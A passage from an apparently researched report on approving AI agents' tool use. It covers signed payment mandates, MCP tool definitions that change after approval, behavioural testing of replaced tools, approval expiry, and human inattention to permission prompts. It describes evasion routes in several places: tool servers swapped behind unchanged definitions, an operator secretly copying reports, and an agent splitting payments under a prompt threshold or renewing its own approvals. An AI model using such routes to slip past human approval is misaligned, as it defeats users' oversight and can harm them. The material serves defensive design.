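Shopping agents need a form of binding that several parties can check. The merchant, the payment provider and the customer each need evidence of what the customer approved, and none of them can simply trust the agent's report. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification of the Agent Payments Protocol, treats the agent as a potential attacker and relies instead on signed records called mandates.

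When the customer is present, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The merchant signs a record of the checkout and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the payment side. Both contain a digest of the merchant's record.
3. A trusted program that doesn't use a language model shows the purchase to the customer and obtains a signature.
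4. The company that holds the customer's payment details verifies the payment mandate before it releases a credential for the payment.
5. The merchant computes the digest of its own record again and compares it with the one in the checkout mandate.

If the price changes after the customer signs, the new checkout record has a different digest and the old mandate no longer matches it. This extends dynamic linking from the amount and payee to everything in the merchant's record.

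The customer may also be absent when the purchase happens, for instance when an agent waits for a price to fall. The customer then signs an "open" mandate beforehand, which sets limits instead of naming a particular checkout. It contains the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant and the payment side check it against every limit relevant to them. To prevent one approval from being used for several purchases, the agent may not present the open mandate again until it has received a rejection of the earlier attempt.

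This second mode protects the customer only as well as the limits do. Suppose the open mandate permits one pair of running shoes for up to €100. A non-refundable pair at €99 meets both conditions, and every digest and signature will be correct. The mandate proves what the customer signed, but it doesn't protect a customer who wanted a refundable pair and forgot to say so.

AP2 is still in development. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026, adding purchases in the customer's absence. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announces that the company is handing the protocol to the alliance, an industry body that develops open standards. The alliance's payments group, which Mastercard and Visa chair, is using contributions from Google and Mastercard as the starting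 point for the alliance's own specifications.

Card companies are working on the same problem. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework would give merchants, card issuers and networks a way to see what the consumer authorised. They don't routinely exchange this information today.

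### What MCP and its clients do when a tool changes

Signatures could also protect tool definitions. *ETDI Concepts* describes the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), a proposed extension to MCP. A developer signs each version of a tool's definition, which includes the permissions the tool needs, and can't alter that version afterwards. The host application verifies the signature and asks the user for approval again with every new version, so ETDI is a form of pinning that also proves where the definition came from.

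The signature prevents an outsider from substituting a different definition under the developer's name. But if the developer turns hostile or someone steals the signing key, the harmful version will carry a valid signature. Protection then comes from the new prompt and depends on the user noticing what changed.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in way to tie an approval to a particular version of a tool. In the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, a tool definition has fields for a name, title, description, icons, input and output schemas, and notes on behaviour, but none for a version number or a digest. A server that changes its tools "SHOULD" notify subscribed clients, but the specification doesn't require clients to subscribe or to seek a new approval after a notice.

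The July release made one change that affects binding. Lists of tools now carry a lifetime, during which a client may reuse its saved copy. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) presents this as a way to reduce unnecessary requests. The specification's example uses 300,000 milliseconds, or five minutes. A host application that compares digests against a saved list could miss a change for that long, so it should still check each outgoing call against the approved schema. The lifetime applies only to the list and does not determine how long an approval should last.

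MCP's maintainers know that the question is open. Under its charter, their security group is to consider whether changes to a tool after approval are "versioning, re-approval, or security events".

Current products mostly don't address the question either. For their survey, which found no client or scanner that asked for approval again when a tool's inputs widened, Ameur and colleagues built a server that changed its `read_file` tool during a session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files the tool could read and added a field for an outside web address, but kept the same name and description. The official MCP development kits for TypeScript and Python forwarded a call that only the new version accepted. Vercel's AI SDK also did so by default, although developers can switch on a check that reports changed tools.

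These three products are toolkits, and their makers could reasonably leave approval to the applications built with them. But the applications whose behaviour the researchers could determine did no better. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, identifies a tool by name in its source code, as Claude Code does in its rules, so an approval still applies after the inputs change. The documentation for Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor doesn't make clear whether they do the same, and the researchers didn't run either product. The survey dates from 30 September 2026 and may soon be outdated.

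### When a tool changes behind the same definition

All the rules so far compare definitions, but the operator of a remote server can replace the code behind `send_report` without changing its definition. In staged tests by Ameur and colleagues, such a change got past pinning, compatibility and SchemaCaps. For software on the user's own machine, a digest of the code and its libraries would reveal the replacement, but users normally have no access to the code running on a remote server.

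ProbeID, the method of Chen and colleagues, tests behaviour instead. When someone first approves a tool, the system sends it up to 512 valid calls and records the responses. Later it repeats a random selection of these calls, removes details that naturally vary, such as timestamps, and compares the new responses with the old ones. If they differ too much, the system refuses the tool. The system keeps the selection secret because a dishonest server could otherwise recognise the test calls and answer only those correctly.

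The number of test calls needed depends on how widely the behaviour has changed. Suppose a tool now responds differently to a share *p* of its possible inputs. If the system draws *m* test calls at random and refuses the tool after any mismatch, the probability of detecting the change is

**1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ**

For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 8 calls detect it about 34% of the time and 64 calls about 96% of the time. If the change affects only inputs outside the recorded set, *p* is zero in the test, and no number of repetitions will detect it.

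Chen and colleagues tested ProbeID with an agent that performed 16 tasks using tools from four servers, some of which they had replaced with corrupted versions. ProbeID reduced the number of tasks in which the agent received wrong values from 15 to 9. The agent appeared to complete every task with or without ProbeID, so a developer who measured only task completion would not have noticed the wrong values.

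All the remaining errors came from two replaced tools that passed every test. One manipulated stored data, and the recorded calls queried data that none of them had created. The other accepted so few kinds of input that only seven distinct test calls were possible, and none triggered the changed behaviour. For eight other replaced tools, whose changes the test could trigger, an exact comparison of responses wrongly accepted the replacement 15.4% of the time with 8 calls, 0.6% with 32 and never with 64 or more. It refused none of the genuine tools.

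A stricter test isn't always possible, because some genuine tools give slightly different answers each time. ProbeID's original thresholds allow for this variation, but that can let small changes through. In a further experiment, ProbeID missed a change affecting one input in twenty in 14 of 22 locally run tools, even when it repeated every recorded call. Stricter thresholds developed later caught more of the replacements, but also rejected every legitimate update tested that changed a tool's answers.

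A mismatch should therefore trigger a new approval, but it doesn't prove an attack. Of the seven real tools whose responses changed during the eleven-week study, three were weather tools that had only received new content. Checking can also be slow, since a full test of a remote tool may take minutes.

ProbeID would help little with `send_report`. Its test calls execute the tool, so Chen and colleagues restrict them to tools that only read data or to isolated test environments. Repeating recorded calls to `send_report` would send old reports to the team again. Even a safe test copy of the server would reveal nothing if the operator began forwarding real reports to an outsider while still returning the usual "sent". The user's best protection is to limit what the agent may put in a report, or to run a locked version of the tool on a machine whose outgoing connections the user controls.

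## Deciding how long an approval lasts

Binding can miss a change behind an unchanged definition, so a standing approval could cover an altered `send_report` for years. Expiry ends that coverage even if nobody has noticed the change. It also helps when something changes outside the tool, such as a contractor joining the team's mailing list, and when users no longer need the reports.

### Ways for an approval to end

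| The approval ends | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| After one use | The user sees the content and destination of each call | Every call needs a prompt |
| When the task is finished | It lasts as long as the user's reason for agreeing | The software must recognise the end of a task, and some tasks run for days |
| When the session ends | It is easy to build, and nothing carries over to later work | Unrelated tasks in one session share the approval |
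| After a fixed term | It applies even to tools in constant use | The prompt returns even if nothing has changed, and scheduled work may stop |
| After a period without use | It removes forgotten access without a prompt | It never ends the approval of a tool in regular use |

One-use approval suits rare actions that are hard to undo, such as a large payment or the deletion of a customer's records. For most other work, it is more natural for approval to last until the task is done. Someone who lets an agent read a folder of invoices to prepare a tax return has no reason to let it keep reading the folder once the return is filed. Many products use the session as a rough substitute for the task, because software can more easily detect when a session ends.

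The weekly `send_report` would prompt the user 52 times a year under one-use approval and four times under a 13-week term. A rule that removes unused approvals would never remove this one, because it is used every week.

### How the change rate and the stakes affect the interval

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that each approved tool has a 3% chance of changing in any week. That is close to the pace of Bharti's registry entries over their first 30 days, although real changes cluster in a few servers. The chance that a tool is still unchanged after 26 weeks is

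**0.97²⁶ ≈ 45%**

so an approval given half a year ago more likely than not covers something that has since changed.

For a user with 30 such tools, monthly renewal produces 30 × 12 = 360 prompts a year, while prompting only when a tool changes produces about 30 × 0.03 × 52 ≈ 47. Only about 45 of the 360 monthly prompts would follow a change, and the other 315 would be for tools that had not changed. Renewal also delays review. If a change is equally likely at any moment between two renewals that are *T* weeks apart, it goes unreviewed for *T*/2 weeks on average, which is about two weeks with monthly renewal and 13 weeks with half-yearly renewal. A prompt triggered by the change has no such delay. Where binding can detect a change, it is therefore better than renewal in both the number of prompts and the delay, and a fixed term is worth the extra prompts only for changes that binding misses.

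To choose the term for those hidden changes, let *c* be the cost of one renewal prompt, *p* the weekly probability of a hidden change and *h* the expected harm from each week that a change goes unreviewed. As long as changes are rare within one interval, the weekly cost is roughly *c*/*T* + *phT*/2, which is lowest when

**T = √(2c / ph)**

With *p* at 3% and *h* worth four prompts, the best interval is about four weeks. Quadrupling either the change rate or the stakes halves it to two weeks, and multiplying the stakes by a hundred shortens it to about three days. At that interval, a tool that runs once a week would have to ask every time.

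The formula assumes that the user discovers the change at the next renewal. If each renewal has only a probability *q* of revealing it, the average delay grows from *T*/2 to

**T × (1/q − 1/2)**

If *q* were 14%, the catch rate in Anthropic's test, a change would go unnoticed for more than six months on average with monthly renewal. The real delay could be much longer, because the renewal prompt for a tool with a hidden change looks the same as the last one. A shorter interval helps little if the prompt contains nothing that could change the user's answer.

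### Removing access that nobody uses

Android revokes an app's permissions after a few months without use, as Visontay and Jiang (2021) describe in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*. This reset covers permissions that the app had to request through a prompt, such as camera access. Google introduced it in Android 11 and from December 2021 extended it to billions of devices with older versions. If the user returns to the app, it has to request the permissions again, when the user wants something from it and has a reason to consider the request.

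Some apps are meant to work in the background without anyone opening them. Their developers can ask the user to switch the reset off, and Android automatically exempts certain apps and permissions that employers control. Google's announcement gives no figures on how many permissions the system removed or how many of those users later restored.

The reset depends on whether someone uses the app, so an app opened every day can keep a camera permission it has not needed for a year. An agent's host application could do better by recording when each approval was last needed. It would also have to decide what counts as use. Android checks whether the user starts the app, so background activity alone does not preserve permissions. Similarly, a host application could count only calls that serve a task the user started. Otherwise, a misbehaving agent could renew an approval by calling the tool.

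### Asking the same question again

Apple tried approvals that expire after a fixed time for apps that record the screen, such as screenshot tools and video-calling software. In early test versions of macOS Sequoia in 2024, users had to renew the permission every week and after every restart. After complaints, Apple moved to monthly renewal and dropped the prompt at restart, as 9to5Mac's *macOS Sequoia will now prompt you monthly (not weekly)* reports. The new button was labeled "Allow For One Month".

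*The Mac Is a Power Tool* (2024) collects users' reactions to the weekly prompts. The technology writer Adam Engst admitted to reading the first prompts only far enough to find the button that allowed the screenshot. He also argued that repeating the question could not improve the answer: "We would need new information to make a different choice." John Gruber, another writer on Apple, welcomed reminders of which apps have sensitive access but objected to repeatedly confirming the same permissions for the same software. These were experienced users with strong opinions, so their complaints don't show how most people responded, but Engst's description fits what studies of habituation would predict.

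There was a reasonable case for some kind of reminder, because a trusted app can change hands. Pixel Envy's *Permissions Pollution* gives the example of Bartender, a Mac utility that needs permission to record the screen. Earlier that year, its developer had sold it to another developer without telling users. But the article points out that Apple's prompt did not name the developer or mention a change of owner, so users could not have learned about the sale from it. A single prompt at the time of the sale, naming the new owner, would have been more useful than a year of weekly ones.

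Apple reduced the prompts again in macOS 15.1, which shows fewer of them for apps that people use regularly and have already accepted, according to *macOS Sequoia 15.1 Release Notes*. This spares users many pointless interruptions, but regular use is weak evidence that someone uses an app willingly. Pixel Envy's *Screen Recording Alert Changes in MacOS 15.1 Beta* gives the example of employers and exam providers whose software records people who can hardly refuse. If constant recording counts as regular use, the people with the most reason to want reminders may get the fewest. Administrators of managed Macs can also switch the alerts off entirely.

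Android's reset and Apple's prompts both make approvals expire, but the reset takes less of the user's attention. It removes unused access, so the user only has to respond if they need that access again. Apple's prompts repeat the same question at fixed intervals, and the user may just say "yes" by reflex again.

### Renewal by machines

Websites also renew their certificates on a fixed schedule, but software can handle the renewal. A TLS certificate is a file that a website presents to prove its identity and set up an encrypted connection. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain name. Browsers then rely on that check until the certificate expires, much as a host application relies on a standing approval.

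The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for these certificates, is cutting their maximum lifetime in stages. The limit fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. In support of the cuts, Wilson (2025) argued in *Voting Period Begins* that a certificate describes the facts at the moment of issue, and the longer it lasts, the more likely those facts are to be out of date. Wilson added that issuers can revoke a certificate early, but this protects users only if several parties act in time, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3* (Zacharopoulos, 2025) reports that 25 of the 30 certificate issuers that voted supported the change.

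Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, estimated the benefit of shorter certificate lifetimes. They looked for stale certificates, which are still valid but could let someone other than the site's current owner impersonate the site. A certificate can become stale when a domain is sold, when a customer leaves a hosting service that holds the site's secret key, or when an outsider obtains the key. They then shortened the lifetimes in their data and counted how many days of staleness this removed.

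| Maximum lifetime | Domain changed owner | Customer left hosting service | Outsider obtained key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 215 days | 35.8% fewer days | 45.3% fewer days | 44.3% fewer days |
| 90 days | 86.7% fewer days | 75.3% fewer days | 75.2% fewer days |
| 45 days | 96.7% fewer days | 97.7% fewer days | 89.6% fewer days |

These estimates are optimistic because they leave out stale certificates that someone would have renewed. The paper's introduction gives a lower range of 29–67% for the 90-day limit. Shorter lifetimes also shorten the danger more than they prevent it. Only 1% of the key thefts happened more than 90 days after the certificate was issued, so a 90-day limit would have avoided very few of those cases.

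Short lifetimes are practical because renewal can be automated. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt is cutting its default certificate lifetime from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and 45 in February 2028. Most users who renew automatically won't have to change anything, according to Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025), which advises against renewing by hand. Let's Encrypt is also reducing how long it reuses a check of who controls a domain, from 30 days to seven hours. Renewals will therefore usually rest on fresh evidence, which Apple's repeated prompts lacked.

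Short terms can cause failures when people have to renew by hand. *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 senior IT and security leaders for Sectigo, a certificate authority. About 61% said that their organisation automated half or fewer of its renewals, and 61% had experienced an outage or other incident involving certificates in the past year. Sectigo has a commercial interest in the subject, and the published figures don't show how many incidents came from missed renewals. An agent's approval can likewise run out overnight and stop a scheduled job while nobody is there to renew it. Let's Encrypt suggests renewing a certificate about two thirds of the way through its life. A host application could similarly ask the user to renew an approval well before it expires, while they are at the computer.

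Automatic renewal can also extend an approval after the reason for it has gone. Ma and colleagues point out that someone who renews a certificate by hand would probably stop when about to sell the domain, while unattended software would keep renewing it. A host application that renews approvals automatically should therefore remove unused ones.

### Renewal when there is something new to say

Medical researchers face a similar problem, since a person who joins a trial may stay in it for years while its risks and procedures change. Under US rules, researchers must tell participants about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. *New Information Provided to Previously Enrolled Research Subjects* (2020), by SACHRP, a committee that advises on protecting research participants, explains that the rules don't set a fixed procedure. Researchers may repeat the whole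 consent process, add a page to the original form or explain the new information in conversation. The committee recommends the least burdensome method that suits the case and advises against making people initial every page after a minor change.

In clinical studies, researchers update participants when they learn something significant, rather than after a set time. Examples of significant findings from the FDA, the US drug regulator, include an unexpected side effect, a known one that proves more frequent or severe, and a new alternative treatment. SACHRP sees no need to tell participants that a study will enrol more people or has raised its upper age limit for new participants. A host application could likewise ask for approval again when a tool gains a way to send data out, but not when it gains a new icon.

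*Respecting Autonomy Over Time* observes that the longer a study runs, the more likely it is to move beyond what participants expected. Likewise, the longer an AI model is used in a treatment or an agent, the more likely it is to change in ways people didn't expect. *Ethical oversight of AI-driven paediatric trials* proposes asking families for consent again when researchers update, retrain or replace a model in a way that meaningfully alters the risks.

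The principle from research ethics is sensible, but there is little evidence that it works. SACHRP notes a lack of data on how review boards handle requests for renewed consent, and expects that practice varies widely across research sites.

### A lifetime for the `send_report` approval

For `send_report`, the host application could combine these approaches. It would tie the approval to the reporting project and end it when the project closes, or earlier if the user runs no reporting task for two months. Once a week, it would check who owns the server's address and, where it has access, who is on the team's mailing list. If nothing had changed, the approval would continue without a prompt. If a contractor had joined the list, the host application would hold the next report and name the new recipient.

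None of these checks would reveal an operator who secretly copies the reports. A monthly "Do you still trust this tool?" prompt wouldn't either, since the user would know no more than before. Ending the approval when the project ends at least limits how many reports the operator could copy.

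## Limiting the number of prompts to what people can attend to

Re-approval and expiry both create more prompts, and each prompt leaves people with less attention for the next. People who see many prompts tend to catch a smaller share of the harmful actions, and researchers have found three separate reasons. People look less carefully at a dialog they have seen before, they come to expect that nothing is wrong, and they may conclude, sometimes correctly, that reading takes more time than it saves. Designers need to distinguish these causes because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

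### Habituation to a familiar dialog

Habituation is a decline in attention to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequence. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it by scanning the brains of 15 people for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed between showings, for example by appearing on a red background or with a small shake.

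Activity in the brain areas that process images fell as participants saw the warnings repeatedly. Eye tracking showed that the average number of times their eyes paused on each warning also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers could separate this decline from ordinary tiredness because they also showed new pictures every day. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent the overall decline. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

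A brain scan can't show whether people make worse decisions, so the same researchers also ran a three-week field experiment. Each weekday, 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own Android phones, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The students had been told to reject any app that requested one of four alarming permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had passed a quiz on those four.

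At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. They saw only about five warnings a day, so habituation does not require many prompts. Risky permissions appeared in 37% of the warnings, so rarity can't explain the decline.

The researchers' statistical model gives a rough price for each prompt. With unchanging warnings, the odds of rejecting a risky app started at about 8 to 1 and fell by just under 3% with each further warning. The average student saw about 71 warnings, which leaves odds of

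**8.0 × e^(−0.027 × 71) ≈ 1.2**

or about a 54% chance of rejection, close to what the researchers observed. The loss per warning was less than half as large when the warnings changed appearance. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds, though this estimate is less certain. Three weeks is too short to tell whether people eventually get used to the variety as well.

Approval prompts pose a particular problem because their layout stays the same while the command inside changes. Vance and colleagues summarise a similar situation in a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. After people had clicked through a dialog repeatedly in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed that its text had changed. In a later experiment by the same group, showing the dialog more often reduced the share who noticed by a factor of three.

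People also bring habits from other software. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested variations of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more users accepted it blindly. The researchers used response time and whether people opened the help text to distinguish considered answers from reflexive ones. They suspect that people had learned to click "yes" because they usually have to accept a licence agreement before they can use a program. Fewer users consented when the request was polite or the buttons presented the decision as voluntary.

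Users therefore don't give even a new approval prompt their full attention. If it looks like the dialogs they have dismissed for years, some will approve it by reflex the first time they see it.

### Rare dangers are easier to miss

Even someone who looks at every prompt may miss a harmful action because harmful actions are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in searches of mammograms, baggage scans and road scenes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

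People are much more likely to miss items that are extremely rare. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players screen baggage. The players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A harmful action that appears once in several thousand prompts is also below that 0.15% threshold.

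Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity (*d′*), which is how well people can tell targets from everything else, from the criterion (*c*), which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. When targets were rare, sensitivity stayed about the same, but people needed more evidence.

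In the standard model behind such studies, the two quantities determine how often people catch a target and how often they raise a false alarm:

**catch rate = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)**

**false-alarm rate = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)**

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. A person with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0 catches 84% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of the other images. If a long run of harmless images moves the criterion to 0.8, they catch only 58% of the targets, and false alarms fall to 4%. They can still tell targets from harmless images as well as before, but they need stronger evidence before they report a target.

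The effect may be weaker for approval prompts than these studies suggest. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, and users of agents often don't find out. Smaller studies also reported more extreme results, which may mean that journals favoured striking findings. Reading a command also differs from spotting a knife in an X-ray.

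A newer explanation is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. If this also applies to approval prompts, a long run of harmless ones is dangerous mainly because people get bored and start thinking about something else.

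In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people detect rare targets, including making them answer more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection, and that they also produced more false alarms. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that a compulsory delay or a second reviewer will raise the detection rate.

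Letting users take back an answer may be more useful. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people often missed rare targets because they responded too quickly, and that they caught these mistakes when they could correct their last response. A host application could show a "cancel" button for a few seconds after a "yes" before sending a payment or deleting a folder. This would help users who notice the danger just after clicking, but not those who never read the prompt.

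### When reading costs more than it saves

Some people ignore warnings because paying attention to them is a bad bargain. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that security advice does more harm than good unless

**cost < Δ*p* × *H***

where the cost is the user's effort, Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm that a victim suffers. Suppose an attack affects 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. Even a perfect defence is worthwhile only if it takes each user less than about one second a day.

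Herley's clearest example was the browser warning about a faulty website certificate. Most attackers didn't use certificates at all, so they rarely triggered the warning, and almost every warning concerned a legitimate site whose certificate was misconfigured or expired. Herley knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm. That was the situation in 2009, but people who see only false alarms still learn to ignore them, and most come to no harm by doing so.

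The same rule can show how long an approval prompt is worth reading. In this invented example, a user sees 100 prompts on each of 230 working days, or 23,000 a year. One of them is for an action that would take ten hours to repair. If reading every prompt carefully raises the chance of catching that action by 50 percentage points, it saves five hours a year on average. That comes to 0.8 seconds per prompt, too little to read most commands. If the host application showed only ten prompts a day, still including the harmful one, each would be worth about eight seconds of reading.

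Higher stakes justify spending more time on each prompt. If the harmful action would take 1,000 hours to repair, even the user with 100 prompts a day should spend over a minute on each, although that would take more than two hours a day. Users may also fail to consider harm to other people. A leaked report may do little harm to the person who clicked "yes" but a great deal to their colleagues, so neglecting prompts can be reasonable for the user and still bad for the employer.

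Because these explanations differ, each remedy should work better against some causes than others:

| Change to the prompts | If users are habituated | If dangers are too rare | If reading isn't worth the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary their appearance | Should help | Little effect | Little effect |
| Let users take back a hasty "yes" | Some effect | Should help | Little effect |
| Make them quicker to read | Little effect | Little effect | Should help |
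| Remove the harmless ones | Should help | Should help | Should help |

Of these changes, only removing harmless prompts should help regardless of the cause. It makes the dialog less familiar, increases the share of remaining prompts that show a real danger, and gives users more time for each one.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

All three explanations are relevant to the test that produced the 14% catch rate. In that test, whose results Anthropic published in August 2026, the company planted one clearly dangerous command among each tester's prompts. It hired the testers through a research vendor, which recorded their answers, for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in an environment built for the study, and only the text of the planted prompt had been changed, so approving it could not cause any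 damage.

Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. The company also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed, or about 5%. Asking them about everything the reviewer let through would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

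The setting is a bigger reason for doubt than chance, since a sample of this size gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. People with nothing to lose may click faster than they would on their own machine, and by Herley's reasoning they would be right to. But people who know someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits what Vance and colleagues found when they followed the same students for three weeks. The reviewer's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

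But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people and can't show that anyone's attention declined. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the late group may have included more people who were careless from the start. Assigning the position of the dangerous command at random, and counting everyone assigned to a late position, would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose the moment. The figures also can't separate habituation from other explanations, because by the fiftieth harmless prompt the dialog is familiar, danger seems unlikely, and careful reading has never caught anything.

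Even near the start of a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A design that kept every user as fresh as the early group would raise the catch rate only from 13.6% to 17%. Showing fewer prompts is therefore only part of the solution, and the prompts that remain must make the danger easier to recognise.

### Whether a 97% approval rate proves inattention

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in everyday use, and suggests that many of them click by reflex. In March 2026, it reported 93%. Users may have become less careful since then, but the mix of users and commands may also have changed.

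People may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is safe. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If one prompt in 1,000 shows a harmful action, a user who refuses every harmful action and nothing else approves 99.9% of the prompts, and a user who never looks approves 100%. An approval rate of 97% is lower than both, so by itself it is almost no evidence of how many harmful actions users catch.

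As evidence, the company reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users of the same product are willing to say no. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which has nothing to do with safety, so the gap can't measure how carefully people check for danger. The test with planted commands is better evidence of inattention because every tester faced an action they should have refused.

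If the objection is correct, it also supports showing fewer prompts. When users rightly approve 97 out of 100 requests, those 97 prompts don't change which actions are carried out, but they do affect how users treat the next prompt.

### A prompt budget

A prompt budget is a limit on how many approval prompts a person should have to answer in a given period. Anthropic's two catch rates can show the benefit of such a limit and when it fails. Suppose an agent performs 100 actions in each of 1,000 sessions, and one action in each session is harmful. One design prompts the user about every action, while another prompts only about the ten in each session that look most dangerous.

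| Design | Harmful action is among the prompts | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about 10, always including the harmful one | 100% | 17% | 170 | 10,000 |
| Ask about all 100, harmful one comes late | 100% | 5% | 50 | 100,000 |
| Ask about all 100, harmful one comes at any point | 100% | 11% | 110 | 100,000 |
| Ask about 10, including the harmful one half the time | 50% | 17% | 85 | 10,000 |
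| Ask about 10 at random | 10% | 17% | 17 | 10,000 |

If the agent always includes the harmful action among the ten it asks about, ten prompts stop more than three times as many harmful actions as 100 prompts do when the harmful one comes late. With ten prompts, users answer about 59 for each harmful action stopped, compared with 2,000 when the agent asks about everything.

That comparison understates how many harmful actions users would catch in the longer session, because some may come early, while the user is still fresh. If testers' early catch rate holds for the first 50 prompts and their late rate applies to the rest, the average catch rate is 11%. Perfect selection still catches more, but the margin narrows to 170 against 110. These figures also assume that the prompts caused the difference between early and late testers, which the experiment can't prove.

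Selection loses when it leaves out too many of the harmful actions. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that the selection includes, asking about ten actions is better only if

***s* × 17% > catch rate when asking about everything**

To match a catch rate of 5%, the selected prompts have to cover at least 29% of the harmful actions, and to match 11% they have to cover at least 65%. A designer who shows fewer prompts without a good way of choosing them will therefore make the product more pleasant to use but less safe.

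In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules stopped 27% of overreach, or about 40% counting the actions that their "never" rules blocked. People who decided on every action stopped 60%. The gap arose partly because the rules let some overreach run without a prompt, and partly because people with rules caught a smaller share of the overreach that they were prompted about.

Deciding when to ask for approval works better if the host application checks what an action would do in the particular case, rather than whether the command is on a list of dangerous-sounding ones. The application can ask when data would go to a new recipient, when money would leave an account, or when nobody could undo the result. With a list, it might always ask before `delete` and `pay` but never before `send_report`, because sending a weekly report looks routine. It would then miss the one call that sends the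 report to a stranger.

The other 90 actions also need some protection, and sometimes making mistakes easy to reverse can provide it. In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a separate check, because users can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. But Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, even now that it has made automated review the default. The two policies are consistent because a person's limited attention does the most good where a mistake is serious and permanent.

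A selection rule can also fail when harm accumulates in small steps. If the host application asks only about payments above €50, an agent can make twenty payments of €49 and spend €980 without a prompt. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile, because a shopping task may consist of many small orders. The host application can catch this by applying the threshold to the task's running total as well as to each payment.

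Finally, the limit should apply to all the prompts a person sees, since one person may use several agents and many other programs. Herley compares users' attention to a common pasture that villagers overgraze, because whoever adds a new piece of advice thinks it will take little attention. Approval prompts create the same problem. Ten tools that each show ten prompts a day produce 100, and no single developer can see the total. An employer or operating system vendor could count prompts across all of them and require each developer to justify its share by showing which harmful actions its prompts would let a user stop.

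## Writing a prompt that a person can judge

Showing fewer prompts gives users more time for each one and can reduce inattention, but users still can't make an informed decision if the prompt leaves out a fact they need.

Felt, Ha and colleagues measured both problems in *Android Permissions* (2012). At the time, Android listed all of an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app. The researchers also watched 24 people install an app, and 4 of them (17%) looked at the permissions. Another ten had never noticed that the screen listed permissions, and two of those ten thought it contained legal terms.

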